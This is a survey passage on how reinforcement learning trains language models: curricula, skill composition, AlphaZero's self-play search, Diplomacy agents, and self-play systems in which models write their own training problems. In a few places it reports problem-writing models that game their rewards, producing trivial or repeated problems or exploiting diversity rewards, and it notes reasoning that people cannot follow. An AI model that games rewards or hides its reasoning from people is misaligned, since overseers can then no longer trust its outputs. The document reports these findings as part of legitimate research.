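A sequence of tasks can do the same job as partial credit if the early ones lead towards the later ones. In another DELTA experiment, the model trained on basic Manufactoria families, then on one of two intermediate families, and finally on HAS, which involves finding patterns in a tape. The intermediate families were about equally difficult for the language models that Sun and colleagues tested. In REGEX, factories look for repeating patterns in the tape, while in COMPR they read the colours as binary digits and compare the number with a threshold. The model mastered HAS almost completely after training on REGEX but stalled at a low success rate after COMPR. The resemblance between the tasks, rather than their difficulty, seems to have mattered.

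Replay reuses the rare successes that do occur. Training normally uses each successful answer once and discards it. Sun and colleagues instead stored successes and, whenever the same puzzle came up again, added up to three recent ones to the new attempts. The sudden jump came earlier, but the model then took longer to converge, probably because the stored answers came from older versions of the model. Showing the model its failed tests and letting it continue its answer also brought the jump forward, but training became less stable and the model often stuck to its original wrong solution. Replay can only speed up learning once the model has had some successes to store.

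In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) looked more closely at what models learn from easier tasks. They used Countdown, a game where the player combines given numbers with the four arithmetic operations to reach a target. For example, 4, 3, 2 and 2 can make 16 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. They trained models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on puzzles with three or four numbers. After training, the smallest model solved 68% of five-number puzzles and 41% of six-number puzzles within 32 attempts, and the largest solved 75% and 45%.

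Longer puzzles might only require more of the same steps, so Park and colleagues also removed one form of solution, A/B + C, and every four-number form that builds on it from the training puzzles. The model still learned to use the missing forms, starting with the three-number one. The base model could already write such expressions, but very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times the training budget. Training therefore taught the model when to use a form it already knew. Since the model practised on none of these puzzles, training did more than make known answers reliable, but the model did not invent a new method.

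Some forms stayed difficult throughout. The smallest model was right 88% of the time when it divided one pair of numbers by another, but 61% of the time when it divided a single number by an expression containing the other three, as in A/(B − C/D). Park and colleagues attribute this to the model having to write the division before it has worked out what to divide by. Models trained on worked examples learned the forms in a different order, so the difficulty seems to come from reinforcement learning rather than from the puzzles.

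A fixed set of training problems also becomes less useful as the model improves, because the model learns nothing from problems it always solves. In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter base model on 12,000 mathematics problems. Within 50 steps, the model solved more than half of them on all eight attempts. That share settled at around 75%, leaving only about 3,000 useful problems.

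Xu and colleagues made new problems by chaining old ones together. In their example, the first problem asks for X, the sum of the solutions of |2n − 7| = 3, so X is 7. The second is an algebra exercise in which Y has replaced the number 1, with the hint that Y is 6 less than X. The model has to solve the first problem before it can solve the second, whose answer is unchanged. A language model wrote the chained problems and checked them before training started.

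Xu and colleagues measured average accuracy per attempt on the 2024 AIME. Ordinary GRPO on the original problems brought the 4-billion-parameter model to 23.3%, chained problems brought it to 30.5%, and a curriculum that worked up to chains of three brought it to 37.9%. A 30-billion-parameter model went from 25.2% to 46.4%. Gains outside mathematics were mostly smaller, and the 14-billion-parameter model did slightly worse on a set of hard science questions. Because these figures are averages per attempt, they could reflect better reliability alone. They do show that the same set of problems can support much more training than it first appears to.

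### Whether separate skills combine

The five-step example depends on the model using a skill it practised separately as part of a longer solution. In *OMEGA* (2025), an earlier mathematics benchmark from several of the DELTA researchers, reinforcement learning on two separate skills often brought a model above 69% on each, but in almost all cases the model then failed on problems that required both. Sun and colleagues suggest that programs are easier to combine than mathematical arguments, because a programmer can often just join two modules, whereas a proof may need a new idea to connect its parts.

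He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption directly in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, using data structures, the lists, trees and tables in which programs store information. They trained one version of a 4-billion-parameter model on single operations, such as inserting 4 at position 2 of a list. They trained another on sequences, such as insert, delete, insert, after which it had to give the final state of the list. Both got the same number of training steps and a pass/fail reward. Training on single operations helped only a little with sequences of one repeated operation, and hardly at all when insertions and deletions alternated. On a task that splits into branches and later merges their results, the model trained on single operations was almost perfect on each operation but scored nearly zero on the whole task. Training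 on sequences improved the model on sequences and generally kept or improved its performance on single operations. A small trial with software tools, in which a request needs either one function call or several, showed the same asymmetry.

He and colleagues also prove a bound that accounts for how well practice covered the situations that come up inside the chain, which the five-step calculation leaves out. The chance of failing a chain of T steps is at most C × ε, where ε is the error rate on single steps in practice and C is larger when coverage is worse. C is at least T when the model can get through the earlier steps. With five steps, an error rate of 10% and perfect coverage, the bound allows a failure rate of up to 50%, close to the 41% in the example. If some situation comes up three times as often in the chains as in practice, C is at least 15 and the bound is at least 150%, which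 guarantees nothing. Halfway through a long solution, a model works with intermediate results that it may never have met in separate exercises, so its accuracy on a single step can easily fall from 0.9 in practice to 0.5 in the chain.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that practice on short combinations avoids some of this. They wrote 25 functions that transform a string of letters, for example by removing repeated neighbours, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model first worked through single-function problems with the definitions in view. The team then deleted the definitions and fine-tuned the model on its own correct answers, so that it had to recall each function from its name. Next, they trained it with reinforcement learning on problems that nested two functions, using a pass/fail reward. They tested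 it on combinations of functions kept out of the reinforcement learning stage.

After reinforcement learning on two-function problems, the model's accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on three-function problems and from 1% to 15% on four-function problems. A model trained only on single functions reached 90% on those but stayed near zero on problems with three or more. The training method also mattered, because repeatedly fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers to the same two-function problems never raised its accuracy on three-function problems above 2.6%.

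Yuan and colleagues also ran the pass@k comparison. On harder problems, the trained model's lead over its base model grew with more attempts, whereas Yue and colleagues had found a crossover. On five-function problems, the lead was 4 points with one attempt and about 25 points with 1,024. Practice at nesting string functions also helped with Countdown, but only for a model that had already learned basic Countdown arithmetic. That model's success rate on three-number puzzles rose from 17% to 35%.

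How new this skill is depends on why the model failed before. Another language model classified the failures on three-function problems, and more than half of the base model's answers ignored the nesting, for example by applying one function and stopping. After reinforcement learning, the model no longer ignored the nesting, and most of its remaining errors were within a single function. The base model had just been fine-tuned on about 116,000 examples, each with a single function. That fine-tuning may have taught it to stop after one function, and reinforcement learning may have partly undone this.

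Other experiments found no such growth. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) gave models pairs of input and output grids and asked for a program that turns the input into the output, built from a set of 119 ready-made operations. After supervised training on one-operation programs, reinforcement learning produced no working two-operation programs. Supervised training on 250 two-operation examples raised the success rate within 64 attempts to 33.6%. The examples had to be chosen carefully because many two-operation programs can be replaced by a single operation. For example, flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally is the same as rotating it by half a turn. Reinforcement learning then added 2.1 points at 64 attempts and nothing at 256 or more, and performance on programs of three and four operations stayed flat.

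A difference between the tasks may explain why the two results seem to conflict. In the string experiment, the problem names the functions and their order, so the model only has to carry them out, and it sometimes succeeded before training. In the grid experiment, the model has to discover which operations to use from about 14,000 ordered pairs, so it may never produce a success to reinforce. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) supports this explanation. On chains of four string functions, reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3% accuracy, even when allowed 80 million tokens. Supervised training on composed examples first raised accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%. With an easier set of functions, accuracy was 48% after supervised training and 61% after reinforcement learning.

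Learning to carry out longer chains is also different from learning a new method. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, separated the two with arithmetic in which arbitrary symbols stand for the numbers 0 to 10. Each problem lists some operations and gives either the starting number or the result, and the model must find the other. Three versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned from worked examples, one to reason forwards from the start, one backwards from the end, and one either way at random. Each solved about 80% of short problems. Reinforcement learning on longer problems then raised the version that knew both methods above 95%, mainly because it learned which method suited which problem. The forwards-only version levelled off at about 60% and the backwards-only version at about 50%. Neither discovered the other method, although working backwards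 only requires undoing the operations in reverse order.

### Training for longer

DELTA's long plateau suggests that some runs end too early. ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning, is a training recipe built on that idea, and its developers claim that long training expands the range of problems a model can solve by reasoning. According to Sun and colleagues, the evidence for this claim comes from two-dimensional letter puzzles, on which the base model did badly. The recipe starts from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers and uses several methods to keep the model exploring. For example, it periodically replaces the reference point of the KL penalty so that the model can move further from where it began in stages.

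Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, wrote the reply. In their comparison, ProRL's second version gained 48 problems, 39 of them outside mathematics, and lost 175. The first version kept its lead over the base model on three types of puzzle, including colouring a graph with 20 points, through the largest number of attempts they tried. On nine other types, the base model caught up. In one hard version of graph colouring, for example, the trained model solved 96% of puzzles on the first attempt and the base model 12%, but both solved all of them within 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, the trained model solved 28% on the first attempt and the base model 4%, but after 1,024 attempts the base model led 40% to 30%.

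On two benchmarks, the 2025 AIME and Minerva, the number of problems the model solved at least once rose partway through training but ended lower than it started.

Wu and colleagues also measured how training changes the probability of good solutions that the model doesn't find by itself. They took worked answers from two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4, and computed their perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between at each token. On 2024 AIME problems that neither the base model nor ProRL solved, the perplexity of Sonnet's reasoning rose from 8.76 before training to 14.91 after it. A factor of 1.7 per token makes a passage of even 100 tokens about 10^23 times less likely. The rise may only reflect a difference in writing style between Sonnet and ProRL, so it doesn't prove that the model moved away from every correct solution.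 Still, because the model uses the same weights for all problems, practice on easy ones can clearly hurt on hard ones as well as help. It helps when the two have something in common, and otherwise it may make solutions to the hard ones even rarer.

On the olympiad problems that ProRL newly solved, perplexity fell, from 1.41 to 1.28 for DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. So ProRL expanded what the model could solve, but in few areas and with larger losses elsewhere. The title of the Wu paper has shifted toward a similarly mixed view. Sun and colleagues cite an earlier version, in which this kind of training "may not escape its origin", and in the revised title it "may or may not".

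### Who lays out the route

In all the clear successes, people decided what the model should practise. Sun and colleagues supplied the tests for partial credit and chose when to switch rewards. Yuan and colleagues invented the functions, taught them to the model one at a time and then set problems that used two. Park and colleagues chose to train on puzzles with three and four numbers before testing on five and six. These experiments are good evidence that reinforcement learning can train a model to produce solutions outside its initial effective support, but none of them tested whether a model could arrange such training for itself.

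Parts of this work look easy to automate. Partial credit needs only a set of tests, a program could switch rewards whenever progress levels off, and in Composition-RL a language model already chained the problems by following a recipe. Choosing the intermediate tasks looks much harder. REGEX and COMPR were about equally difficult, but only REGEX led to a solution to HAS. A proposer rewarded for problems of suitable difficulty, like the one Zhao and colleagues built, would have received about the same reward for either task. Sun and colleagues could explain the difference because they knew what a solution to HAS looks like, which nobody knows for an unsolved problem.

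## How AlphaZero surpassed human play, and which conditions it needed

AlphaZero went from random moves to better play than any human's without people choosing what it practised, unlike the models in the experiments with partial credit and easier tasks. It was the third in a series of DeepMind programs. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, first learned to imitate expert moves and then improved by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero learned Go from self-play alone, and AlphaZero extended nearly the same method to chess and shogi. Both later programs combine a neural network with a search through possible continuations of the game.

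### One round of self-play

The network takes a board position s and outputs p, a probability for every move, and v, an estimate of the result for the player whose turn it is. The estimate ranges from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Training starts from random weights, so at first both outputs are meaningless.

Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many short continuations on a simulated board. For each move a, the search keeps the network's probability P(s,a), the number of simulations N(s,a) that have taken the move, and the average value Q(s,a) of the positions those simulations reached. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give the selection rule. Each simulation repeatedly takes the move with the highest

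Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

where the sum counts all visits to moves from that position and c is a constant that sets the amount of exploration. When a simulation reaches a position that the search has not yet examined, the network evaluates it, and the result feeds into the averages of all the moves that led there. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that the network thinks likely, and it shrinks as a move collects visits. For a neglected move, it keeps growing as visits to the other moves add up.

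Suppose a position has three legal moves, c is 1, and every simulation through a given move returns the same value.

| Move | Network's probability | Value returned | Visits after 41 simulations | Score after 41 | Visits after 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | +0.2 | 38 | 0.315 | 49 |
| B | 25% | −0.2 | 3 | 0.200 | 8 |
| C | 5% | +0.6 | 0 | 0.320 | 743 |

The search does not try C in its first 41 simulations. By then A has 38 visits, which lowers its score to 0.2 + 0.70 × 6.40/39, or 0.315. C has no visits, so its score has risen to 0.05 × 6.40, or 0.320. The 42nd simulation therefore tries C and finds a value of 0.6, and C gets nearly all the simulations after that. AlphaZero used 800 simulations per move in training. After 800 simulations in this example, C has 93% of the visits, although the network rated it lowest.

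The shares of visits form a new set of move probabilities, π, which is usually much better than the network's own p. The program picks a move using π, searches again from the next position, and continues until the game ends and the rules give the result z. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) · log p(a)

plus a small term that stops the weights growing too large. The first part pulls the value estimate towards the actual result, and the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those from the search. In the example, the second part would fall from about 2.8 to 0.3 if the network learned to match π. The next games start with the updated network, so the search no longer needs 41 simulations before it tries C and can spend them looking further ahead. The search improves on the network, the network catches up, and the improved network makes the search stronger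 again.

AlphaZero's search compares all three moves before the game continues, and it does so in every position, so one long game yields hundreds of training targets. GRPO does no such search. A program that just sampled its moves from the network would play C in one game out of 20, and it would learn only whether it won that game, which also depends on every other move.

This works only if the value estimates are roughly right. If the network valued the position after C at −0.5 and deeper simulations didn't correct it, C would get a single visit in 800, and training would make C even rarer. The results of finished games correct such mistakes because they come from the rules, not from the network.

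The search would also overlook a good move if the network gave it almost no probability. To prevent this, Silver and colleagues mix random noise into the probabilities at the root, the position from which the search begins, with a weight of 75% on the network's probability and 25% on the noise. The noise comes from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random shares that add up to 1. With the setting used for Go, a few moves receive most of the noise in each draw. If a move has a probability of 0.01% and receives a fifth of the noise, its starting probability becomes 5%, the same as C's. On an empty Go board, any particular move receives more than a tenth of the noise in about one search in 170, which happens often over millions of games. The search can still reject the move if it turns out badly. In the 2017 AlphaZero preprint, Silver and colleagues adjust the noise to the typical number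 of legal moves in each game, one of the few settings that differ between games.

### What the programs achieved

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice. The first run lasted about three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours the program was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had taken months to train, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. The second run used a larger network and lasted about 40 days and 29 million games. That program beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. AlphaGo Master had learned first from human games and had won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals.

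Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict expert moves from a database of human games. It predicted 60.4% of them correctly, which was a record at the time and better than the self-taught network. A player built on it was stronger at first, but the self-taught player overtook it within 24 hours. Imitation can filter out mistakes that individual players make, as it did in the chess network of Zhang and colleagues, but not mistakes that strong players share.

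This experiment compares imitation with self-play, but it doesn't test a program that starts from human games and then plays itself for just as long. AlphaGo Master comes closest, but it also used hand-designed features of the board, so we can't tell from its defeat whether the human games held it back. The results convincingly show that human games were unnecessary in Go, but they are weaker evidence that the games were harmful.

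The self-taught program also learned in a different order from people. After three hours it played like a beginner, greedily capturing stones. It then found standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later preferred variations that nobody had known. Human beginners learn ladders, which are long capturing sequences, early on, but the program mastered them only much later in training.

Self-play turned random weights into a very strong player, but the program also needed search during the game to reach its full strength. Silver and colleagues tested the final network without search, letting it play its most probable move each time. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, the network alone scored 3,055 and the full program 5,185. The network alone was slightly weaker than the first published AlphaGo, which scored 3,144 and had beaten the European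 champion using its own search on 176 graphics processors. Most tests of reinforcement learning in language models are closer to the test of the network alone, since they sample answers without a search.

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, the journal version of the AlphaZero paper by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reports longer matches than the preprint did. AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, after four hours of training. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, the leading shogi program, and 61% against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero. In Go, it needed 30 hours of training to overtake the program that beat Lee Sedol, compared with 8 hours in the preprint, and the full Go run lasted 13 days.

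AlphaZero's training was short but took a great deal of computing. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games, and the preprint gives 44 million games for the nine-hour chess run, or about 1,360 per second. During play, AlphaZero examined far fewer positions than its opponents, 60,000 per second against Stockfish's 60 million, because the network directed the search to promising moves. AlphaZero still beat Stockfish with only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

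AlphaZero needed almost no adjustment between chess, shogi and Go. *Learning to Play*, a 2026 book on reinforcement learning and games, calls it surprising that one design could master all three. It puts the number of possible positions at about 10^47 in chess and 10^71 in shogi, so the number of positions was not an obstacle, and other features of the three games mattered more.

### Five conditions, and whether language models meet them

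**Exact rules and an exact outcome.** Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of Go that they built into AlphaGo Zero, most importantly perfect knowledge of the rules, which the search uses to work out the position after each move and to score finished games. A language model has an equivalent when it writes formal proofs, because a proof checker accepts or rejects them by fixed rules. Programming comes close if the tests are good. Most other requests, such as for an essay or a business plan, have no rules that settle whether the response succeeded, and a judge who scores it may be wrong.

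**A small set of legal moves.** A player of Go has at most 362 options, including passing. AlphaZero's chess network has outputs for 4,672 moves, and the program sets the illegal ones to zero, leaving few enough for 800 simulations to explore. A language model chooses among perhaps 100,000 tokens at each step, all of them legal, and an answer can run to thousands of steps. Pretraining makes the choice manageable by giving nearly all the probability to a few sensible tokens. But the continuations a search would consider then depend on the base model, much as the elicitation ceiling predicts.

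Research on the board game Diplomacy suggests that a small set of moves is helpful but not essential. Players compete for territory on a map of Europe, and each turn they give orders to all their units at once, often with more than 10^20 possible combinations. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trained an agent called DORA without human games. In a two-player version, France against Austria, top players were invited to practise against DORA as much as they liked and then play 26 counted games. DORA's average score was 78% after a correction for luck.

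DORA's network proposes some sets of orders. The program then varies them by changing the orders of neighbouring units, and keeps a variation if it does better against the opponent's expected play. The agent's rating was 927 without this step, 956 with random alternatives, and 1,023 with local variations. In one position that Bakhtin and colleagues describe, only two actions would dislodge a crucial French unit, and random choice would find one of them about once in a million tries. Local variation helps because in Diplomacy, a small change to a good plan is much more likely to be good than a random plan is. This is partly true of programs too, since an almost working program is often a few edits away from a working one, but it may not be true of proofs that need a new idea.

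**An opponent at one's own level.** AlphaZero plays against itself, so its opponent improves as fast as it does. In Go, one side wins every game, even when both play at random, so AlphaZero can learn from the first game. The language-model experiments used fixed sets of problems, which don't adapt to the model's level. Unlike a Go program, a language model also needs pretraining to get its first success. After that, it needs problems that get harder as it improves, which training with a proposer and a solver tries to provide.

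**Fast simulation.** In chess, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move in about 40 milliseconds. It could return to a position repeatedly and try different moves because the simulated board behaves exactly like the real one. A language model meets this condition when it writes short programs or formal proofs, since it can return to any point in a half-written answer and checking the result takes fairly little compute. Generating text still takes much more compute than evaluating a chess position. The condition fails for laboratory experiments and conversations with customers, because nobody can rewind them and try again hundreds of times.

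**A two-player zero-sum game.** In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss. Two-player zero-sum games give self-play a well-defined target, the minimax equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) explains that in a balanced game, a player who follows the equilibrium doesn't lose on average, whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, choosing each option at random a third of the time guarantees an even result on average against anyone. An agent trained only against itself can therefore be prepared for opponents it has never played.

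In practice, training only approximates the equilibrium. An opponent that Bakhtin and colleagues trained specifically to exploit the two-player DORA beat it 90.5% of the time, even though DORA had beaten the best human players.

A language model solving a mathematics problem has no opponent, so it doesn't meet this condition, but it doesn't need to because the verifier already defines success. Not meeting the condition matters when a model has to explain, negotiate or work alongside people, because several ways of doing these things can be equally good, and the model has to use the one that people expect.

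### Diplomacy with seven players

The full game of Diplomacy has seven players, who need temporary alliances to make progress. In the "no-press" version they cannot talk to each other, so they have to coordinate through their moves. A unit can support another player's attack, but only if the support order exactly matches the attack. Either of two plans may work if everyone follows it, but a player who follows the other plan does badly, like someone driving on the left where everyone else drives on the right.

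Bakhtin and colleagues trained DORA from scratch on this game too and tested it against SearchBot, an earlier agent that learned from human games. They also trained a third agent, which started from networks trained on human games and improved through self-play. In each test, one agent played against six copies of another, so an agent as strong as its opponents would score about 14.3%.

| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
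|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a separate training run | 7.5% |
| Human-started agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-started agent | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-started agent | 2.2% |

DORA had learned to play well among its own copies, since a single SearchBot among six DORAs did terribly, but its way of playing fit badly with anyone else's. Even two runs of the same program that differed only in their random starting points produced agents that did poorly when playing with each other. The human-started agent did far better among human-like players, and self-play had clearly made it stronger than SearchBot. It did best when Bakhtin and colleagues stopped training early and left the human-trained network that proposes its moves unchanged throughout self-play. So in this game, more self-play could not replace the human data, from which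 the agent learned which of many workable conventions the other players follow.

Language is a convention of the same kind. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* points out that if agents learned a cooperative game from scratch and could send each other free-form messages, they would almost certainly not end up speaking English. They would then be poor partners for an English speaker, so the paper trains its agents to stay close to human play. The mixed-language reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero may be a mild case of the same problem, since its reward depended mainly on the final answer and nobody had to follow the steps. An odd private notation would do little harm in a proof that a machine checks, but a model that gives people advice needs to use a convention they share, which it can learn only from people.

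### Is human data dispensable?

Google DeepMind (2017) presented AlphaGo Zero as a step towards algorithms that reach superhuman performance "with no human input". In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, extend this idea to AI in general (Silver and Sutton, 2025). They argue that AI systems have nearly used up the best human data, which doesn't contain new theorems and technologies anyway. Rewards from human judges also limit an agent, because it cannot discover a strategy that its judges fail to appreciate. AlphaZero had neither limit, and it found strategies that changed how people play chess and Go. Silver and Sutton think the field gained generality when it turned to language models but lost this ability to discover knowledge independently.

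They propose to recover it with "grounded" rewards, which measure consequences in the world. A language tutor could be rewarded for its student's exam results, and an agent that designs materials could be rewarded for their measured strength. People would still choose the goals, and their feedback could adjust how the reward combines these measurements.

Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue this. According to Exame's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás da startup bilionária de IA* (2026), AlphaZero is the main model for the company's planned "superlearner", and the company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion without an established product. In an interview reported in Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*, Silver compared human data to a fossil fuel that had provided a shortcut, and systems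 that learn for themselves to a renewable fuel. Investors take the idea seriously, but their funding isn't evidence that it works outside games.

On a narrower reading, AlphaZero shows what is possible with a perfect simulator, and little about tasks without one. The AlphaGo Zero paper describes the method as "most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information", meaning games in which both players can see everything. Silver and Sutton partly agree, writing that earlier game-playing agents did not get from simulations with precise rewards to open-ended problems in the real world. Their main example from mathematics, AlphaProof, still began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by people, far less human data than a language model uses, before generating a hundred million more.

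Supporters of the broader reading can point to MuZero, a later DeepMind program that Silver worked on. It matched or beat the best programs at chess, shogi and Go, though its search used a model of the game it had learned instead of the rules. So a built-in simulator isn't strictly necessary. But MuZero still needed to practise on the real game, where each attempt took almost no resources and ended with an exact result.

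The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* reports that Ineffable Intelligence plans to use such learned simulations, called world models, for agents that keep adapting over months or years. Sutton is wary of relying on simulators. According to the page for his 2026 podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he thinks the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations from experience. If he is right, a search inside a learned model of a business or a laboratory would often find plans that work only in the model, and slow, expensive real trials would limit how fast agents improve.

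The two readings disagree much less about proofs and programs. A computer can check these by rules nearly as exact as those of chess, using little compute per attempt, so even someone who credits AlphaZero's success to its simulator has reason to expect superhuman results. Training would still need to start from human text, because random typing doesn't produce proofs that a checker accepts, but that text wouldn't have to limit how good the model could become.

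## Models that write their own training problems, and why progress stalls

A language model that writes its own training problems could, like AlphaZero playing against itself, face a challenge that grows with its ability. A proposer writes the problems and earns a reward for those that a solver gets right only some of the time. As the solver improves, the proposer has to write harder problems to keep earning rewards, so in theory the process could go on indefinitely. In practice, most published systems stop improving early, and some get worse.

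### What the proposer earns

The proposer's reward usually depends on the solve rate p, the share of the solver's attempts at a problem that succeed, like the 1 − p that Zhao and colleagues use in Absolute Zero. Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Explorer-Zero*, use

1 − |2p − 1|

which is highest when the solver succeeds half the time. If p is 0.1, then 2p − 1 is −0.8, its absolute value is 0.8, and the reward is 0.2.

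| Solve rate | Reward in Explorer-Zero | Reward in Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two formulas look very different at a solve rate of 10%, but they are closer in practice because the trainer has to estimate the solve rate p from a few attempts. If the solver makes eight attempts at a problem it solves 10% of the time, there is a 43% chance that all eight fail and the proposer earns nothing. The average reward under Absolute Zero's formula is then (1 − p) − (1 − p)^8, which is 0.47 at a solve rate of 10% and peaks at 0.65 when the solve rate is about 26%. With 64 attempts, the peak moves to about 6%. So the number of attempts partly determines how hard the problems get.

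Both formulas measure only difficulty. Two problems with the same solve rate get the same reward even if only one leads towards something useful. Most of the failures below follow from this.

### Absolute Zero and R-Zero

Absolute Zero starts with a pretrained model and no training problems. The same model writes the problems and solves them. It first writes a small set, then sees a few earlier problems as examples each time it writes a new one. There are three kinds of problem. In deduction, the solver predicts a program's output. In abduction, it gets the program and the output and has to find an input. In induction, it gets examples of inputs and outputs and has to write the program. Python runs each proposed program and rejects any that crashes, does something unsafe, or gives different results on different runs, which would leave the problem without a fixed answer.

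R-Zero, which Huang, Yu and colleagues introduced in 2025, starts with two copies of the same model. One writes questions, and the other, the solver, attempts each question several times. The solver's most common answer counts as correct, with no check by running Python.

A majority vote over the solver's own answers is a weak verifier. Suppose the solver gives the same wrong answer on 60% of its attempts at a problem and the right answer on the other 40%. The vote selects the wrong answer, the measured solve rate is 60%, and the proposer would receive a reward of 0.8 under Explorer-Zero's formula. Training then makes the wrong answer more common. The proposer's reward is highest when the solver's answers are split, which is also when the vote is least reliable.

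Liu, Belli and colleagues ran R-Zero as a baseline on three simulated environments: ALFWorld, a household described in text; ScienceWorld, a text-based science laboratory; and AppWorld, a set of imitation apps that a model controls by writing code. They adapted the vote so that the end state that most attempts reached counted as correct. The table gives success rates on the environments' own test tasks, for a 4-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld and a 30-billion-parameter model on AppWorld.

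| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 7% | 25% |
| R-Zero | 24% | 25% | 47% |
| Frozen proposer that also writes the checks | 66% | 36% | 52% |
| Explorer-Zero | 85% | 43% | 60% |
| Human-written tasks | 96% | 50% | 63% |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-written tasks | 99% | 63% | 69% |

R-Zero clearly helped, but a proposer that never learned did better because it supplied proper checks. Explorer-Zero avoids voting in another way. Its proposer explores the environment and carries out its own task, so every task is known to be possible. The program saves the state the proposer reaches, and the solver succeeds if it ends in the same state. The program also saves intermediate states, and a failed attempt earns credit for each one it reached.

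In an ablation, meaning a rerun with one component removed or changed, the model scored 4.8% on ScienceWorld when the proposer wrote tasks without trying them and a vote decided the answers. That is worse than no training. The model scored 24.7% when the proposer had to carry out the task first, and 42.9% when partial credit was added as well.

The developers of these systems soon reported problems, and *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collects several of them. Absolute Zero's proposer tended to write trivial problems, such as programs that return their input unchanged. R-Zero improved early and then declined, as did Dr. Zero, a similar system for models that search for information. *Self-Questioning Language Models* needed carefully tuned prompts to keep its problems reasonable.

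### Trivial problems and repeated ones

One possible reason that proposers write trivial problems, even though they earn nothing when the solver always succeeds, is that harder problems often earn nothing either. Under Absolute Zero's formula, the proposer earns 0.125 if the solver fails one of eight attempts at an easy problem, but zero if the solver never gets the problem right or the program crashes. Liu, Qi and colleagues offer a broader explanation. Training reliably improves the solver, but nothing guarantees that the proposer improves as fast, so its problems teach the solver less and less.

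A proposer can also write the same problem again and again. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write complete games in Python and then play them. The model normally sees passages from human documents before it writes. In a run without the documents, it produced the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row. The normal run produced 68 effectively different games per 100, and the run without documents produced 4.

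One remedy for repetition is to limit duplicates. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) trains a model on optimisation problems, such as finding the cheapest production plan, and limits how many stored problems can have the same type, number of variables, number of constraints and direction (maximising or minimising). This stops exact repetition, but a proposer could get around it by adding one variable to the same template. The *SPADE* paper cites another researcher's work in which a proposer learned to exploit rewards for diversity, and outside documents kept the problems varied for longest.

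*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) measured the same effect without any training. Several models each wrote 1,000 requests with no examples to start from, and the most varied set contained the equivalent of about 12 distinct kinds of request. Starting from a pool of human-written examples raised the figure to 29, more than the 20 in the pool itself. So a model can write a narrow range of requests even when it knows a great deal, and a modest amount of outside material can widen that range.

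### Self-Guided Self-Play

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the loop runs much longer than in earlier work. They fixed a list of hard theorems and measured how many their system could eventually prove. The theorems are written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs, so the verifier is almost impossible to fool.

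Self-Guided Self-Play has three roles. The solver tries to prove theorems. The proposer, called the Conjecturer, is given a theorem the solver hasn't proved yet and writes an easier one that should help prove it. The guide scores the easier theorem for relevance and clarity. All three roles start as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already trained heavily by reinforcement learning to write Lean proofs. The solver and proposer then learn separately, while the guide stays fixed.

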